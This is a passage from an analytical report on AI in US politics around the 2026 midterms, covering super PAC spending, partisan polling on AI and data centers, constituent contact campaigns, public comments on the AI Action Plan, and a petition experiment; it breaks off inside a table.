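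The money gave Andrews something to attack, and her nickname for Graham, "Data Center Darline", tied the senator to an unpopular industry. Graham ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor on the same ballot (Gioino, 2026, *South Carolina rejects the senator Trump hand-picked*), so a bad year for Republicans can't fully explain her loss. Something about Graham, Andrews or the Senate race itself also lost her votes.

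AI money is one possible explanation, and another is that voters resented a president choosing the previous senator's sister. Trump's three rallies for her may have hurt her with voters who were angry at him. Walker (2026) reports in *Democrat Annie Andrews Will Take Over Lindsey Graham’s South Carolina Senate Seat* that Republicans also lost Senate seats in Iowa, Texas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and Kansas. Leading the Future was not a major spender in those races. The South Carolina result shows that about $5 million of AI money was not enough to save a weak candidate in a very bad year for her party. Finding out whether the money made her position worse would require a survey of South Carolina voters.

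### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing the result of any race. If it supports 40 incumbents who are certain to win and flips a coin to choose a side in 10 close races, about 45 of its 50 candidates, or 90%, will win even if its ads have no effect.

White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, deals with this by sorting races by independent forecasts. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean". If they rate it "Likely" or "Solid", White counts money for the favorite as backing a likely or certain winner. White reports the results separately and adds up dollars as well as victories, so a $5 million loss counts for more than a $50,000 win.

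Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, claimed victories in 86 of 93 races in 2026, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races, including primaries. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting losing candidates.

The crypto and AI industries spent $250 million on the midterms, about $170 million from crypto and $79 million from AI. Headlines about "crypto and AI" losing the midterms combined the two industries' money. The morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. Crypto groups spent about $64 million of that on one race, the Ohio Senate election.

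The two industries do overlap. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have given heavily to both Fairshake and Leading the Future, which share a strategist. Larsen made his fortune in crypto, but White classifies his super PAC, You Can Push Back, as focused mainly on AI regulation.

The table covers only AI money in seven contests where at least one of the two main networks took a side. Some of the spending was in the primary, before the candidates faced each other.

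| Race | Network and the side it took | Spending | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | $5.2 million | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Flint (R) | $590,000 | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Moskowitz (D) |
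| Florida 25th | Public First for Singer (R) | $857,000 | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Marques (R) | $960,000 | Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Evans (R) | $600,000 | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of the four races it entered, and Public First in two of its four. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though its own record was only slightly better. In Florida's 25th District, where the two networks opposed each other, the winner was the candidate backed by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules.

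The candidates' parties explain this pattern much better than their sponsors do. Democrats won and Republicans lost whichever network helped them, except in Nebraska. The Republican who won there had also benefited from $13.5 million of crypto money against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn, about 50 times what Public First spent.

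## Which party voters trust on AI

Voters who want stricter AI rules can reward a party for supporting them only if one party seems more likely to deliver. Most polls in 2026 found no clear favorite on AI in general. A poll taken after the midterms found Democrats well ahead on data centers, but an advocacy group with a stake in the result paid for it.

### How a party comes to own an issue

In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) developed the theory of issue ownership and tested it on American elections from 1960 to 1992. Voters think each party handles some problems better than its rival. Candidates therefore talk mostly about the problems their own party is thought to handle better, and the party with the better reputation on the problems voters are worried about tends to win.

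These reputations can be very lopsided. In a 2002 poll reported in *Issue Ownership and Representation* (Egan, 2006), 70% of independents trusted Democrats more on the environment and 70% trusted Republicans more on terrorism. Independents were more evenly split on corporate fraud, which had only just become a national scandal, favoring Democrats 56% to 44%.

In *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?*, Stubager and Slothuus (2012) used a survey of 4,018 Danes to test four ways a party can gain such a reputation. People credited the party they already supported, the party they agreed with, the party whose record in government they liked, and parties with strong ties to the social groups most affected by an issue. All four mattered, but party loyalty usually mattered most, so any poll on trust partly measures which party people like.

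Ties to social groups last for decades, but a bad record in government gives the other party only a temporary advantage, which Petrocik called a "lease", while voters blame those in power. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that American parties give priority to the issues they own when they pass laws and spend money, but neither perform better nor offer more popular policies on them. By this account, a party could come to own AI by legislating on it for years, even if most voters would have preferred different laws.

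Neither party has much reason to campaign on an issue if voters don't clearly trust one party more on it. Suppose an ad campaign could get 10,000 people to vote for whichever party they trust more on one issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found Democrats 14 points ahead on health care in July, so ads about health care would give Democrats a margin of 1,400 votes. On AI, Republicans led by only two points in the December 2025 survey by Russell and colleagues, so most of the 10,000 would have no preference and Republicans would gain a margin of only 200 votes.

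### Polls on AI and on data centers

Some polls made it easy for respondents to reject both parties. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% thought both parties would handle AI inadequately and 24% saw little difference between them. In a Fox News poll the next month, only about 3% did not pick a party. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, considered the Democrats' five-point lead too small to show a clear advantage. Most respondents picked their own party, though 13% of Republicans chose the Democrats.

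Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that by October, slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans on AI, but many still trusted neither party or were unsure.

| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator Research, reported by Russell and colleagues | December 2025 | Party trusted more to handle AI | Republicans 25%, Democrats 23%, majority neither or unsure |
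| NBC News, reported by The Washington Times | February–March 2026 | Party better on AI, with ways to choose neither | Republicans 20%, Democrats 19%, 57% neither |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | April 2026 | Party that would better handle AI | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% |
| New York Times/Siena, reported by Rothschild | September 2026 | Party trusted more to handle AI | Small Republican lead |
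| Rasmussen Reports | September 2026 | Party with the advantage on AI | Significant Democratic lead |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Party trusted more to handle AI | Small Democratic lead, many neither or unsure |
| Hart Research for Climate Power, reported by NJTODAY.NEWS | After the November 2026 election | Party with the advantage on AI data centers, among battleground voters | Democrats ahead by 21 points |

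Most issues don't leave a majority without a preference between the parties. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025), from the same month as Navigator's first poll, only 30% saw no difference between the parties on health care or were unsure. The figure for redistricting, which many voters find obscure, was 52%.

Democrats were ahead on almost everything in autumn 2026, so their small lead on AI was a relative weakness. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave them a 12-point lead in the House vote in late September, 51% to 39%, and found that independents sided with them on both AI and the economy. According to Rothschild, AI was the only bright spot for Republicans in the New York Times/Siena poll.

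Trump's record on AI gave Democrats an opportunity, but many voters were evidently unhappy with his party on the issue without being convinced that Democrats would do better. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 19% approved of his AI policy and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it.

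The Hart Research poll suggests data centers were different. According to NJTODAY.NEWS, neither party had an advantage on the issue in August. After the election, 56% of battleground voters thought Trump and his party cared more about data centers than about the public, while 20% disagreed. A 21-point lead would be larger than the Democrats' 14-point lead on health care and the environment in Pew's national poll.

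The sponsor, Climate Power, promotes clean energy and released the figures in a memo urging the new Democratic majority to adopt its policies. A year earlier, Lodes (2025) had offered Democratic candidates a "playbook" on the same group's behalf in *Rising energy costs dominated the ballot in 2025*. NJTODAY.NEWS's account doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people interviewed. People who had just voted for Democrats for other reasons may also have preferred them on data centers.

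Independent polling supports the direction of the result but not its size. Governors' Wind Energy Coalition's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reproduces the findings of a Politico survey of Americans conducted in October. Nearly half named Republicans as the party keenest on building data centers, compared with 38% in January, and 44% named Democrats as the party they expected to stop local projects. People who vote on the issue need to know where a party stands, but knowing its position is not the same as trusting it.

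Politico also found that a Democrat who opposed a local data center would gain support from 47% of respondents, compared with 36% for a Republican. That 11-point gap is about the same as the Democrats' lead in the House vote, so it may just reflect the party's popularity. A candidate who supported a data center would lose support from 41% of respondents if Republican and 39% if Democratic.

Democrats may have created their advantage through advertising. The two parties had spent similar amounts on data-center ads by the end of August, when Hart found no advantage for either, and Democrats then spent five times as much as Republicans in the general election. But Trump was also praising data centers and losing popularity over those months, so the advantage can't be attributed to the ads alone.

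In Petrocik's terms, the Democrats' advantage looks more like a lease than ownership. Voters could blame Republicans, who held the White House while utility bills rose and companies built data centers. From 2027, Democrats will control Congress and many more governorships, and voters may start blaming them for the next rate increase. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, Daron Shaw, the Republican on Fox's polling team, called opposition to data centers "a short-term win" and thought attitudes toward AI and its regulation were still fluid.

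### Divisions within the parties

Data centers are also the AI subject on which the parties' politicians differ most. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral and 5 is the most favorable to AI. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

Republicans disagree openly about AI regulation, a division within the party that close averages can hide. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argues that AI is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wants to remove red tape and make the United States the easiest place to build. Republican leaders failed twice to attach federal preemption to must-pass bills, according to Toscano and Stone. Trump then told Sacks and another official to propose a "minimally burdensome"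 national framework. Representative Jay Obernolte of California worked with the White House on such a framework, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released her own large proposal.

Some Republicans also broke with Trump over data centers. Fortune (2025) reported that Hawley and others were worried about how data centers would affect electricity rates, and that some observers expected them to become a "populist wedge issue", one that splits a party's supporters. In August 2026, Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a pause on construction, and the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns warned the industry that Senator Husted could lose his seat in Ohio over the issue.

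Trump's supporters were divided too. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of people who identified with his MAGA movement wanted development of advanced AI to continue while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. But 40% of the same group opposed a data center within 10 miles of where they lived, and 29% were in favor.

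Trump softened his language as the election approached. In August he had mocked communities that refused data centers. In late October he was still promoting construction, but he encouraged developers to pay a "dividend" to the places where they build, and wrote that unpopular projects became "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". McKenzie Wilson of Blue Rose Research warned Democrats that Trump might switch sides entirely, as he often had on unpopular issues.

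Democrats disagree about whether to stop data centers or set conditions for them. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York approved a one-year statewide moratorium on new projects. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania set standards for permits instead, and Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia offered priority grid access to data centers that invest in clean energy, according to NJTODAY.NEWS.

Hochul had also weakened the RAISE Act, New York's law on catastrophic risks from AI, before signing it. A politician can therefore be strict about data centers and more accommodating about AI itself. Four survey researchers argued in Talking Points Memo that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to regulate AI. Their survey is better evidence of an incentive to regulate data centers, since the most common objections to a local project were environmental harm (28%) and a worse quality of life (15%).

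### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

In January 2026, Politico asked adults about data centers in two ways, according to *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). Half supported a plan to build more of them, with support at 61% among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 49% among those who voted for Kamala Harris. When another question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers, support fell to 28% among Harris voters, and from 36% to 15% among people undecided about the midterms.

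The second question added both Trump and AI, so either could have caused the drop. Barry Rabe, a University of Michigan professor, thought both contributed but suspected that Trump's name mattered more because the drop was largest among Democrats and undecided voters. Politico could test this by adding two versions of the question, one that mentions only Trump and one that mentions only AI.

Republicans' and Democrats' views of local data centers were already diverging without any such prompt. In December 2025, support minus opposition was +15 among Republicans and −5 among Democrats, a gap of 20 points. In CNBC's October 2026 poll, it was −11 among MAGA supporters and −76 among Democrats, a gap of 65 points. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and MAGA supporters are only some Republican voters, but Democrats clearly moved further against data centers. Republicans also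 turned against them, with 52% opposing one in their community in the August survey published by Talking Points Memo.

Opinion of the AI industry is also dividing by party. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it was very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI. Bishop (2025) found that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life but differed widely in how much they trusted the country to regulate it.

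Democrats and Republicans are much less divided over the rules themselves. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. The AI Policy Institute, which wants such oversight, conducted that poll.

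Voters may come to trust different parties on different AI concerns. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that concern about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly because more Democrats became concerned. That concern fits easily with the environment, an issue on which voters already trust Democrats more. Competition with China fits the Republican reputation on national security. Neither party has an obvious advantage on harms to children, since about 80% of the people surveyed by Toscano and Stone wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for such harms. Neither has an obvious advantage on catastrophic risk either. In the same survey, 69% supported major penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and support in the Republican-leaning states was generally at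 least as high.

A partisan fight could make AI matter more in elections. Voters would more easily see differences between candidates, and Alvarez and Morrier found that proposals that divide the parties tend to affect people's choices more. The party with the more popular position would also have a reason to keep talking about AI.

But the same fight could divide the majority that now supports regulation along party lines. In December 2025, about 60% of each party's supporters wanted more regulation. Suppose that rose to 80% among Democrats and fell to 35% among Republicans. In a country split evenly between the parties, 57.5% would still want more regulation. In a district that is 70% Republican and 30% Democratic, support would fall from 60% to 48.5%, and the district's representative could safely vote against it. National AI rules would then be much harder to pass, because most bills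 need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and a Republican president can veto them.

Owning AI as an issue could also make a party less attentive to the public. Egan found that parties tend to be ideologically rigid on the issues they own and to ignore what citizens want when they write laws on those issues.

Voters are divided over data centers, and building them does not yet have majority support among Republicans, even though a Republican president has urged them to support it. That may be because people can judge a proposed building near their home for themselves. Voters are more likely to adopt their party's opinion of a bill on testing advanced AI models, because few will ever read it.

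## Calls, letters and public comments on AI policy

People who want stricter AI rules can call or write to a legislator or comment when a federal agency asks, without waiting for an election or deciding which party to trust, but few do. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told Congress that only one in seven eligible voters had contacted their representative about anything in the past year. In Neblo's view, most of the others were frustrated rather than satisfied and believed that Congress didn't care what they thought.

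With so few people writing, a few hundred messages can stand out, and a small, well-organized group can look like a large one.

### How a message reaches a legislator

For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior congressional aides in 2017 about how their offices handle constituents' messages. Staff enter calls, letters and emails into a database and label each one by topic and position. Many offices also check addresses to screen out people who live elsewhere. Before a vote, an aide can look up how many people wrote on each side. In some offices, staff also go over the week's most common subjects with the member, according to *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018).

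A mother's long letter about her son and a chatbot may therefore reach her senator as one of 40 messages in favor of a bill on AI and children.

Most messages to congressional offices are form emails, which an advocacy group writes and its supporters sign. Staffers estimate that form emails make up 66% to 90% of messages, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. In the House, these emails arrive through a separate channel, which makes them easy to set aside. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues about replying to a constituent who had apparently forgotten signing a form email and insisted they had never written.

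Henderson and colleagues also ran an experiment in a 2016 survey of 101 senior aides. Each aide imagined that the office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, with similar or different wording, and rated their likely response from 1 to 4.

| Letters received | Likelihood of telling the member | Weight in advice to the member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
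| Similar wording | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Different wording | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Increasing the number of letters from 2 to 20 made much more difference than increasing it from 20 to 200. Similar wording lowered both ratings by about half a point. Only about four in ten aides thought the letters would be at least somewhat representative of their constituents.

The aides were predicting their own behavior, and they have reason to say they listen. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey that calls for the same caution. In it, 88% of congressional staff said personalized emails influenced their bosses, but only about a fifth of those staff said the emails had a lot of influence.

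On most bills, legislators' offices hear almost nothing from the public, so aides contact the people they think a bill would affect. Henderson and colleagues call this "provoked petitioning" and found that it favors organized groups. For a bill on testing advanced AI models, an aide would probably call AI companies and a few researchers, and would have a much harder time finding a paralegal who is worried about her job.

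### Whether contact changes votes

Field experiments do not rely on what aides say about themselves. In 2011, Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole worked with a group campaigning for a Michigan bill to require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned some state legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls and others none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed.

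*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not detectably vary with the number of calls. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that even a few calls may be enough to influence their votes.

An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found an even larger effect, 20 points, from an average of three emails per legislator, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence for people considering such campaigns. Each of these legislators represented only about 3,000 people, so the proportionate number for a congressional district would be about 760 emails.

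Hearing from constituents may influence legislators more than a good argument does. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found that lobbyists' policy expertise had no effect on legislators' positions. But those lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, whereas lobbyists usually rely on relationships built over years.

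Calls would probably have less effect on a major AI bill than they did in Michigan and New Hampshire. Bergan warns that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and expects smaller effects on prominent, partisan issues. An obscure state bill on chatbots might resemble the Michigan case, but a bill that AI companies are spending heavily to defeat would not.

*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The range for Congress is 810,000 to 17 million. That range may be too narrow, because the estimate is based on the assumption that each extra message adds to the effect, and in Michigan 65 calls had no more effect than 22.

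### What staff think constituents want

Offices rarely commission polls, which could tell them what the whole district thinks, and their impressions of public opinion are often wrong. In the 2016 survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked senior aides what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large public surveys. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across states and districts, yet 91% of aides underestimated it. Similarly, 78% underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide emissions.

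Aides' guesses leaned toward their own opinions. Those who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with unions and citizens' groups were less accurate. When asked about letters on a bill, aides considered letters from a large local company's employees more representative than ones from ordinary constituents. Working for a member in a close race generally didn't make aides more accurate.

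Fewer than one in ten of the invited aides took part, though those who did resembled the rest in most respects. Later research described in Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* also found that political insiders project their own views onto the public, but it found less evidence that they generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

None of the five policies concerned AI, but if the pattern holds for AI, an aide who thinks regulation would slow innovation may assume the district agrees, even where most people want more rules. Aides seem to have a better sense of how much the issue matters to voters, since few aides in the Punchbowl survey expected AI to be a top issue in the midterms.

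Correcting these mistakes might change votes. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the legislature was about to consider. They sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, who then voted in line with local opinion much more often than the other half. A reanalysis that allowed for legislators sharing the results put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate, but *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016) later reported a coding error in the reanalysis.

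Legislators may not want the information, though. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter 2020) reports two later field experiments that tried to correct officials' mistakes, and Henderson and colleagues cite this work as a sign that offices take little interest in polls even when they can get them. New Mexico's legislators may have used their results because they covered a specific bill and arrived shortly before the vote. A group that wanted to influence a vote on AI could copy that approach by polling each district on the bill.

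### Campaigns on AI bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to reduce catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, prompted one of the earliest large campaigns to contact officials about AI. Supporters say over 4,000 people called Governor Gavin Newsom's office that September to ask him to sign it, a figure repeated in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

The organizers seem to have known that offices discount identical messages. *Join the SB 1047 coalition* gave callers a script but deliberately gave letter writers no template, telling them to use their own words and name their town.

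The bill's supporters counted four thousand calls in a month, or roughly 140 a day, enough for any office to notice. Their count leaves out anyone who called to oppose the bill. It amounts to about one call for every 10,000 Californians, while supporters claimed the backing of 77% of the state's voters. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether rules should depend on the cost and computing power used to build a model.

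The next large campaign opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Three of the groups involved announced 25,000 petitions in the first two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) reports that on June 17, 2025, a wider coalition that included all three groups said over 60,000 Americans were urging the Senate to drop the ban. The second figure probably includes the first, so adding them would count many people twice. Neither announcement gives separate counts for people who called or wrote in their own words and people who signed a prepared text.

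If the 60,000 people were spread evenly across the states, there would be 1,200 in each. *Writing Your Representatives* puts a typical member of Congress's mail at 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now. The campaign may therefore have added less than half a week's mail to each senator's office. But that mail normally covers all subjects, so 1,200 messages on one provision could still have made it one of the week's most common topics.

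People opposed the ban on state AI regulation for different reasons. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media and technology, called the state laws "AI safety laws". The campaign page *Urge your senators to oppose the ban on state AI regulation* warned about police surveillance and advised people to phone because calls have more impact. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, also asked its supporters to spend five minutes calling. A senator's tally would show all these people as opponents of the ban, but not whether they feared for their children, their privacy or control over advanced AI.

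The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An opinion article in The Hill credits an outcry from conservatives, liberals, lawmakers and parents. The calls may well have helped, but state officials and some prominent Republicans also opposed the ban, and the vote was too lopsided to show which opponents mattered most.

Campaigns about catastrophic risk from AI have continued even when no vote is pending. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, says its online tools have helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, offers a similar tool for writing emails.

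One person often sends several messages. An earlier ControlAI count of over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers came from just over 30,000 people, or about five messages each. An American who uses a tool like ControlAI's once can send three messages in a few minutes, to two senators and a representative. ControlAI's tool lets people write their own text or send a form letter, and the total doesn't show how many did each.

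Even if all 195,000 messages had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 360 over the whole campaign. By the estimate in *Writing Your Representatives*, the messages would then have had roughly a one in ten chance of changing the outcome of a single vote. The true chance is probably lower, since most of the messages weren't timed to a vote.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives a rare estimate of a campaign's results. ControlAI's British supporters sent over 10,000 emails, which persuaded an estimated 5 to 10 members of Parliament to sign the group's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI reports more than 110 parliamentary supporters in total and says about half of the lawmakers it briefs in person go on to support the campaign. Most of the support evidently came from briefings, though lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already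 be sympathetic.

| Campaign | Count | Kind of contact | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Over 4,000 people | Calls to the governor | Supporters of the bill |
| Ban on state AI laws, first two weeks | Over 25,000 | Petitions | Organizers |
| Ban on state AI laws, to June 17, 2025 | Over 60,000 people | Not specified | Organizers |
| ControlAI | Over 195,000 messages | Sent through its online tools | ControlAI |
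| ControlAI, United Kingdom | Over 10,000 emails | Sent by people on its mailing list | An evaluation of the group |

Every count in the table of calls or messages to American officials comes from the organizers, who benefit from large numbers. Legislators' databases would give a better count and would include messages from the organizers' opponents.

These campaigns also make catastrophic risk more prominent than it is in polls or campaign ads. Messages about extinction did badly in tests on the general public, but a few thousand committed people are enough to fill an inbox, so people who care strongly about an issue can have influence far beyond their share of the vote.

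### Public comments on the AI Action Plan

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and accept public comments before the rules take effect. An agency must consider the relevant comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Officials are supposed to judge comments by their evidence rather than by how many people sent them, so one comment with good data can matter more than many short complaints.

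The public comment process favors organizations that can afford experts, and AI companies know more about their own systems than anyone else. But *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 potential American regulations, and its findings complicate the view that companies use comments to control what regulators know.

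The largest set of comments on AI came in response to a White House request for information in February 2025. The request concerned the planned AI Action Plan, which was to set out the administration's priorities. A request for information is less formal than a proposed rule, and officials have no duty to answer the comments. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 responses shortly after the March 15 deadline, and NITRD, the federal office that helped run the process, eventually published 10,068.

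The White House (2025) said this "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in AI. The total was about 30 times the 326 comments the Commerce Department received in 2024 on AI models whose weights anyone can download (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025, *Lost in Translation*). It amounted to about one comment for every 34,000 Americans.

Individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, or about 93%, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 95% of those, or nearly 9,000, were about AI and copyright, and many focused on harm to artists. More than 90% were very short and negative. Copyright hardly features in polls on AI, where privacy, jobs and children dominate.

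People chose whether to write, and creative workers evidently did so far more often than others, so the responses can't be the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) calls them. They are better evidence that artists and their supporters had become an issue public, a group of people who care strongly about a particular issue.

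Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One discarded comment said that AI "has no place in the future of America". Removing such comments makes sense in a study of policy proposals, but it also excludes some of the strongest opposition to AI.

Meta, Google, OpenAI and several investment firms asked for light regulation and for national rules that would override state ones. Unlike most large companies, Anthropic stressed safety, and it wanted developers to be required to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Civil rights groups asked for bias audits and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

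*AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the plan the White House published on July 23, 2025.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection for copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals, some organizations | Did not mention copyright |
| National rules that override state AI laws | Large AI companies and investors | Told agencies to consider limiting funds for states with burdensome rules |
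| More data centers and electricity | Many organizations | Promised faster permits and fewer environmental rules |
| AI education and retraining | Many organizations, including Amazon and Google | Included both |
| A national privacy law | Many organizations | Left it out |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses of AI | Many organizations | Set none |

Companies got much of what they wanted, while individuals got almost nothing they had asked for. But the companies may not have changed the administration's mind, because many were asking for what Trump already intended to do. He had ordered officials to remove "barriers to American leadership" in AI before anyone commented.

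On copyright, the plan gave neither side what it wanted. According to Mintz, several large technology companies had supported training AI on publicly available copyrighted material. Trump took a similar position in his speech announcing the plan, but the plan itself did not address the subject. The nearly 9,000 comments may have made officials more cautious about putting that position in writing, or officials may have preferred to leave a difficult legal question to the courts.

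Aaronson and Moreno compared the Commerce Department's 2024 request for comments with consultations in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and Colombia, which drew 73. None of the three governments publicized its request widely, and officials in all three appeared unresponsive to the comments they received. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the responses, and only one response was classified as coming from an individual.

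## Petitions and the difference between saying and signing

Signing an online petition takes less effort than calling a senator, and many people tell researchers they would do it, but far fewer sign. In an experiment on AI by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition and about 3% did.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment was part of the survey the researchers ran just before the 2024 American election. It covered 11,418 adults: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Respondents first answered several pages of questions about robots, AI and jobs. A computer then randomly assigned each person to read one of three short statements by an invented politician, or to a control group that read nothing.

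The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. None mentioned mass death, loss of control over AI, children or data centers, so the experiment is about worries over jobs.

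Next, respondents said whether policymakers should intervene and which policies they preferred. The researchers then described three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement, and told Americans that the petitions would go to the president and every member of Congress. Respondents could choose one petition or decline. Those who chose one received a link to it on the survey's last screen.

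### From 43% to 3%

In the control group, 45% said they would sign a petition, fewer than the 64% who wanted intervention. The pessimistic petition attracted 17%, the balanced one 16% and the optimistic one 12%. Willingness was slightly lower in the whole sample, at almost 43%, and 320 people signed:

0.43 × 11,418 ≈ 4,910 people who said they would sign

320 ÷ 4,910 ≈ 0.065, or about 1 in 15

Some of the other 14 probably never meant to sign, but the survey's design also made it easy to drop out. Battiston and colleagues wanted to show the link right after asking the question, but the polling company did not allow it. Respondents first had to answer more questions, about their income, household and trust in institutions, and had finished the paid work by the time they saw the link.

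Signing also meant giving up the anonymity the survey had promised. To reassure people who feared being identified, the researchers added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country, for a total of roughly 270, nearly as many as the real ones.

People who preferred the optimistic petition seem to have been the least likely to actually sign. They made up about 27% of the willing signers in the control group, but the optimistic petition received only 12% of the real signatures. The balanced petition received 52% and the pessimistic one 36%. In a follow-up survey, even people who had chosen the optimistic petition expected the other two to be more popular, so some may have been reluctant to support an unpopular view in public.

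Battiston and colleagues calculate that the 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. These figures are the sample result scaled up to each country's population, not a forecast. The respondents were paid to spend about 15 minutes answering questions about AI and then received a petition and a link, whereas most people never come across a real petition.

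The totals also combine petitions with conflicting demands. If American signers split the same way as the whole sample, about 2.4 million of the 6.8 million signatures would support protecting workers from AI and 0.8 million would support promoting AI. The rest would support both.

### What the political statements changed

The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

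| Statement | Wanted policymakers to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Said they would sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
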